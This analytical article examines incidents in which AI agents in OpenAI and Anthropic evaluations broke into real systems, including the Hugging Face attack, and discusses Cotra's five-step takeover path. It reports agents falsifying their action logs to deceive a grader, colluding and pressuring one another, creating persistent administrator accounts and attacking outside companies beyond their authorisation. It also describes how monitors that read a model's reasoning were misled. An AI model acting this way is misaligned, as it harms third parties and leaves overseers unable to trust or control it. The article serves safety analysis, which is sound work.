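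Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated grader would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to deceive this grader, and became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

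Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and it classified the grader as the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The motive matters because an agent that is only looking for an answer can stop when it finds one, while trying to deceive a grader gives an agent a reason to falsify its records.

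Some agents falsified the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised which command it ran or altered the command's output. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the grader, not people. But a person reading the same records would also have been misled. Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about how far this went. The altered records came from OpenAI, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

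Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered warning a human, and none did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no easy way to report anything.

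### How reliable is this account?

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out how narrow this period was. The period excluded the training runs in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the main source on those events is OpenAI, the company at fault.

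The investigators' understanding changed a great deal as they got more data. On their second visit, their records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the falsified commands on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them records from the agents responsible for more than 95% of the messages. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

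The roughly 1,300 records were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

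The message counts come largely from simple text searches, so they are more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend on the AI's reading. The finding that no agent warned a person also depends on that reading, but a warning that reached somebody at OpenAI would probably have become known anyway.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and a much more detailed analysis of the first three.

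In all four, Claude was looking for a flag in a fictional company's network. The instructions did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copying data and deleting records | The company was real but must be part of the exercise | No run stopped because the target was real |
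| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation | The public registry removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while Claude was preparing another |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into a company's application | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company's name | It stopped by itself |

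In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has analysed this case in less depth, but does not consider it more serious than the others.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, it judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but not noticeably less likely to continue. It abandoned its original route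 only when told plainly that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

Reminding the model of its limits also lost much of its effect within three turns. When researchers replayed part of the run and inserted a reminder to attack only authorised systems, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

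The research model's decision to stop looks better, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about half of such runs would stop within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might carry on indefinitely. The model stopped far more reliably when its instructions included a legitimate way to end a broken task, which it always took within four turns of losing its target.

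Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. However, an agent can mislead its supervisors without trying to. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. An accidental connection therefore does not explain every case. OpenAI reported a separate incident the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face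 breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Fatimah (2026) reported the Hugging Face attack for the broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a significant security incident". But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the 17,600 actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI". It separates what the models did from what the systems around them permitted.

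Part of this dispute is about what "rogue" means. Many of these agents were rogue if the word means knowingly exceeding what their operators allowed, but neither report shows that any of them had plans of their own that went beyond their task, which a stricter definition would require. Safety researchers also use the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents running inside a company without its knowledge or control. The agents on the message board came close to this for a few days, but OpenAI had started them, and most were still trying to get a better score on the test it had given them.

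### Cotra's path to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in her newsletter a few days after the reports. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or found an answer file, while the attack involved over a thousand agents working together on projects that outlasted many of them.

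The takeover she has in mind would start inside an AI company and proceed as follows:

1. Agents establish a hidden deployment that keeps running without the company's knowledge.
2. They tamper with the security and monitoring systems that could reveal it.
3. They recruit newer and more capable models, and try to make those models serve the group.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI.
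5. Governments and armies have by then come to depend on these systems, so the group can seize physical power.

On 30 August she clarified that she expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027. Some readers had thought she was predicting a takeover in that time. She thought the later steps could plausibly follow, but gave no date for them.

Her "50%" measures how far the agents' behaviour has changed, not the probability of a takeover. She compared the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. But a large change on these measures is weak evidence of how difficult the remaining steps are. To get beyond the first step, agents would have to deceive people for months instead of a grader for days, and keep the same aims as newer models replaced them.

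OpenAI's report describes an incident that is stronger evidence for the first step than the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for its intruder-detection software. The report doesn't describe the agents disabling that software, and an alert from it led staff to stop the tests the same day. But the agents had obtained much of the access that a hidden deployment would need.

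### Reward hacking, persistence or poor security?

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to copy a program that it could test but not see. It broke into where the program was stored, submitted an exact copy and received a reward. As one of the training runs behind the research model went on, agents probed their surroundings for unauthorised routes more often.

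An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. Its researchers simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with steps that even the least skilled model could have carried out. None of the eight released Claude models they tested attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation left out much of the real incident, including its scale, but the result suggests that cheating in training can lead to far more serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

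Reward hacking may therefore explain the attack without making it less worrying. The agents sought access and used deception to pursue an aim that OpenAI had not intended, which is a small-scale version of what people who expect an AI takeover predict. But a problem is easier to fix when its cause is known. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Those rates are still high, although the models always wrote that they thought the situation was simulated, which it was.

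Anthropic's account also shows why a company might not apply a fix. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found a version trained without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

The case for blaming poor security is also strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for external controls. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the software store, so a more careful company might have failed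 too. And monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning can fail, as it would have with Mythos 5.

OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better security would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and if they had been better aligned, they would not have attacked it even with the connection open.

### Which steps did the agents reach?

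The Hugging Face attack clearly reached the third of the five steps from tool to takeover, which is acting against instructions. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and one of them noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test's own server.

It is less clear whether any of them reached the fourth step, persisting when people try to stop them. They bypassed automatic blocks and created administrator accounts that would have outlasted their runs, but nobody told them to stop while they could still respond. The main coordinators stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the others that its access no longer worked. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how these agents would react to a deliberate shutdown.

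The Anthropic incidents only just reach the third step, because the instructions set no explicit limits on where Claude could search. Mythos 5 still went well beyond what anyone setting the exercise would have approved. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub also reached the third step, and OpenAI was able to pause it. None of the incidents came near the fifth step.

### A joint effort that lasted for days

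The argument that unreliable agents cannot take over assumes that they will fail at long, difficult efforts. The Hugging Face attack makes that assumption much harder to defend for groups of agents. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator, at times issuing about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and used vetoes to protect shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

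Many agents were also willing to fail their own task to help the rest. To learn how the test's systems worked, the group needed volunteers for experiments that could permanently crash an agent's environment. Coordinators looked for agents that had little time left or no longer expected to pass, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer promised to help, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others, and it appears to have eventually gone ahead.

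Individual agents made many mistakes. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or reported nonexistent patterns in system failures. The group survived these errors because it had hundreds of members and most failures did it little harm, since nobody was fighting back for most of the attack.

The agents also never achieved their main goal. They spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, when submitting a calculated flag would have been enough. They were much better at getting into computers than at working out whether they needed to, which would be a serious weakness in a takeover. But they had a reason for caution, since each could submit only once and would not see the result.

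### What was missing

A takeover would require lasting aims. Most of these agents wanted to pass a test, and that aim would have ended with the test. Some also wanted to make the whole group more capable, even when this didn't improve their own scores. This is the most worrying motive in either report, because more access and better tools would always serve it. Still, the agents wanted access and tools mainly to help each other cheat.

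The agents also had no resources of their own. They stored files in other people's accounts and ran commands on outside computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's chips, within budgets OpenAI had set. OpenAI's report does not describe any attempt to copy a model's weights elsewhere. Mythos 5 wanted an email account, but signing up required a phone number, so it tried to find some cryptocurrency with which to buy a number. That failed, and it found a free email service instead.

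The two companies stopped the agents after discovering them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 areas of the software store that agents had used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

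Later agents built on the work of earlier ones. The agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, although they ran on a different model. Other new agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and began signing their messages as the first group had. None of this required any agent to stay running or to plan for its successors. To be sure of ending such an effort, a company would have to find both the agents and everything they had left behind.
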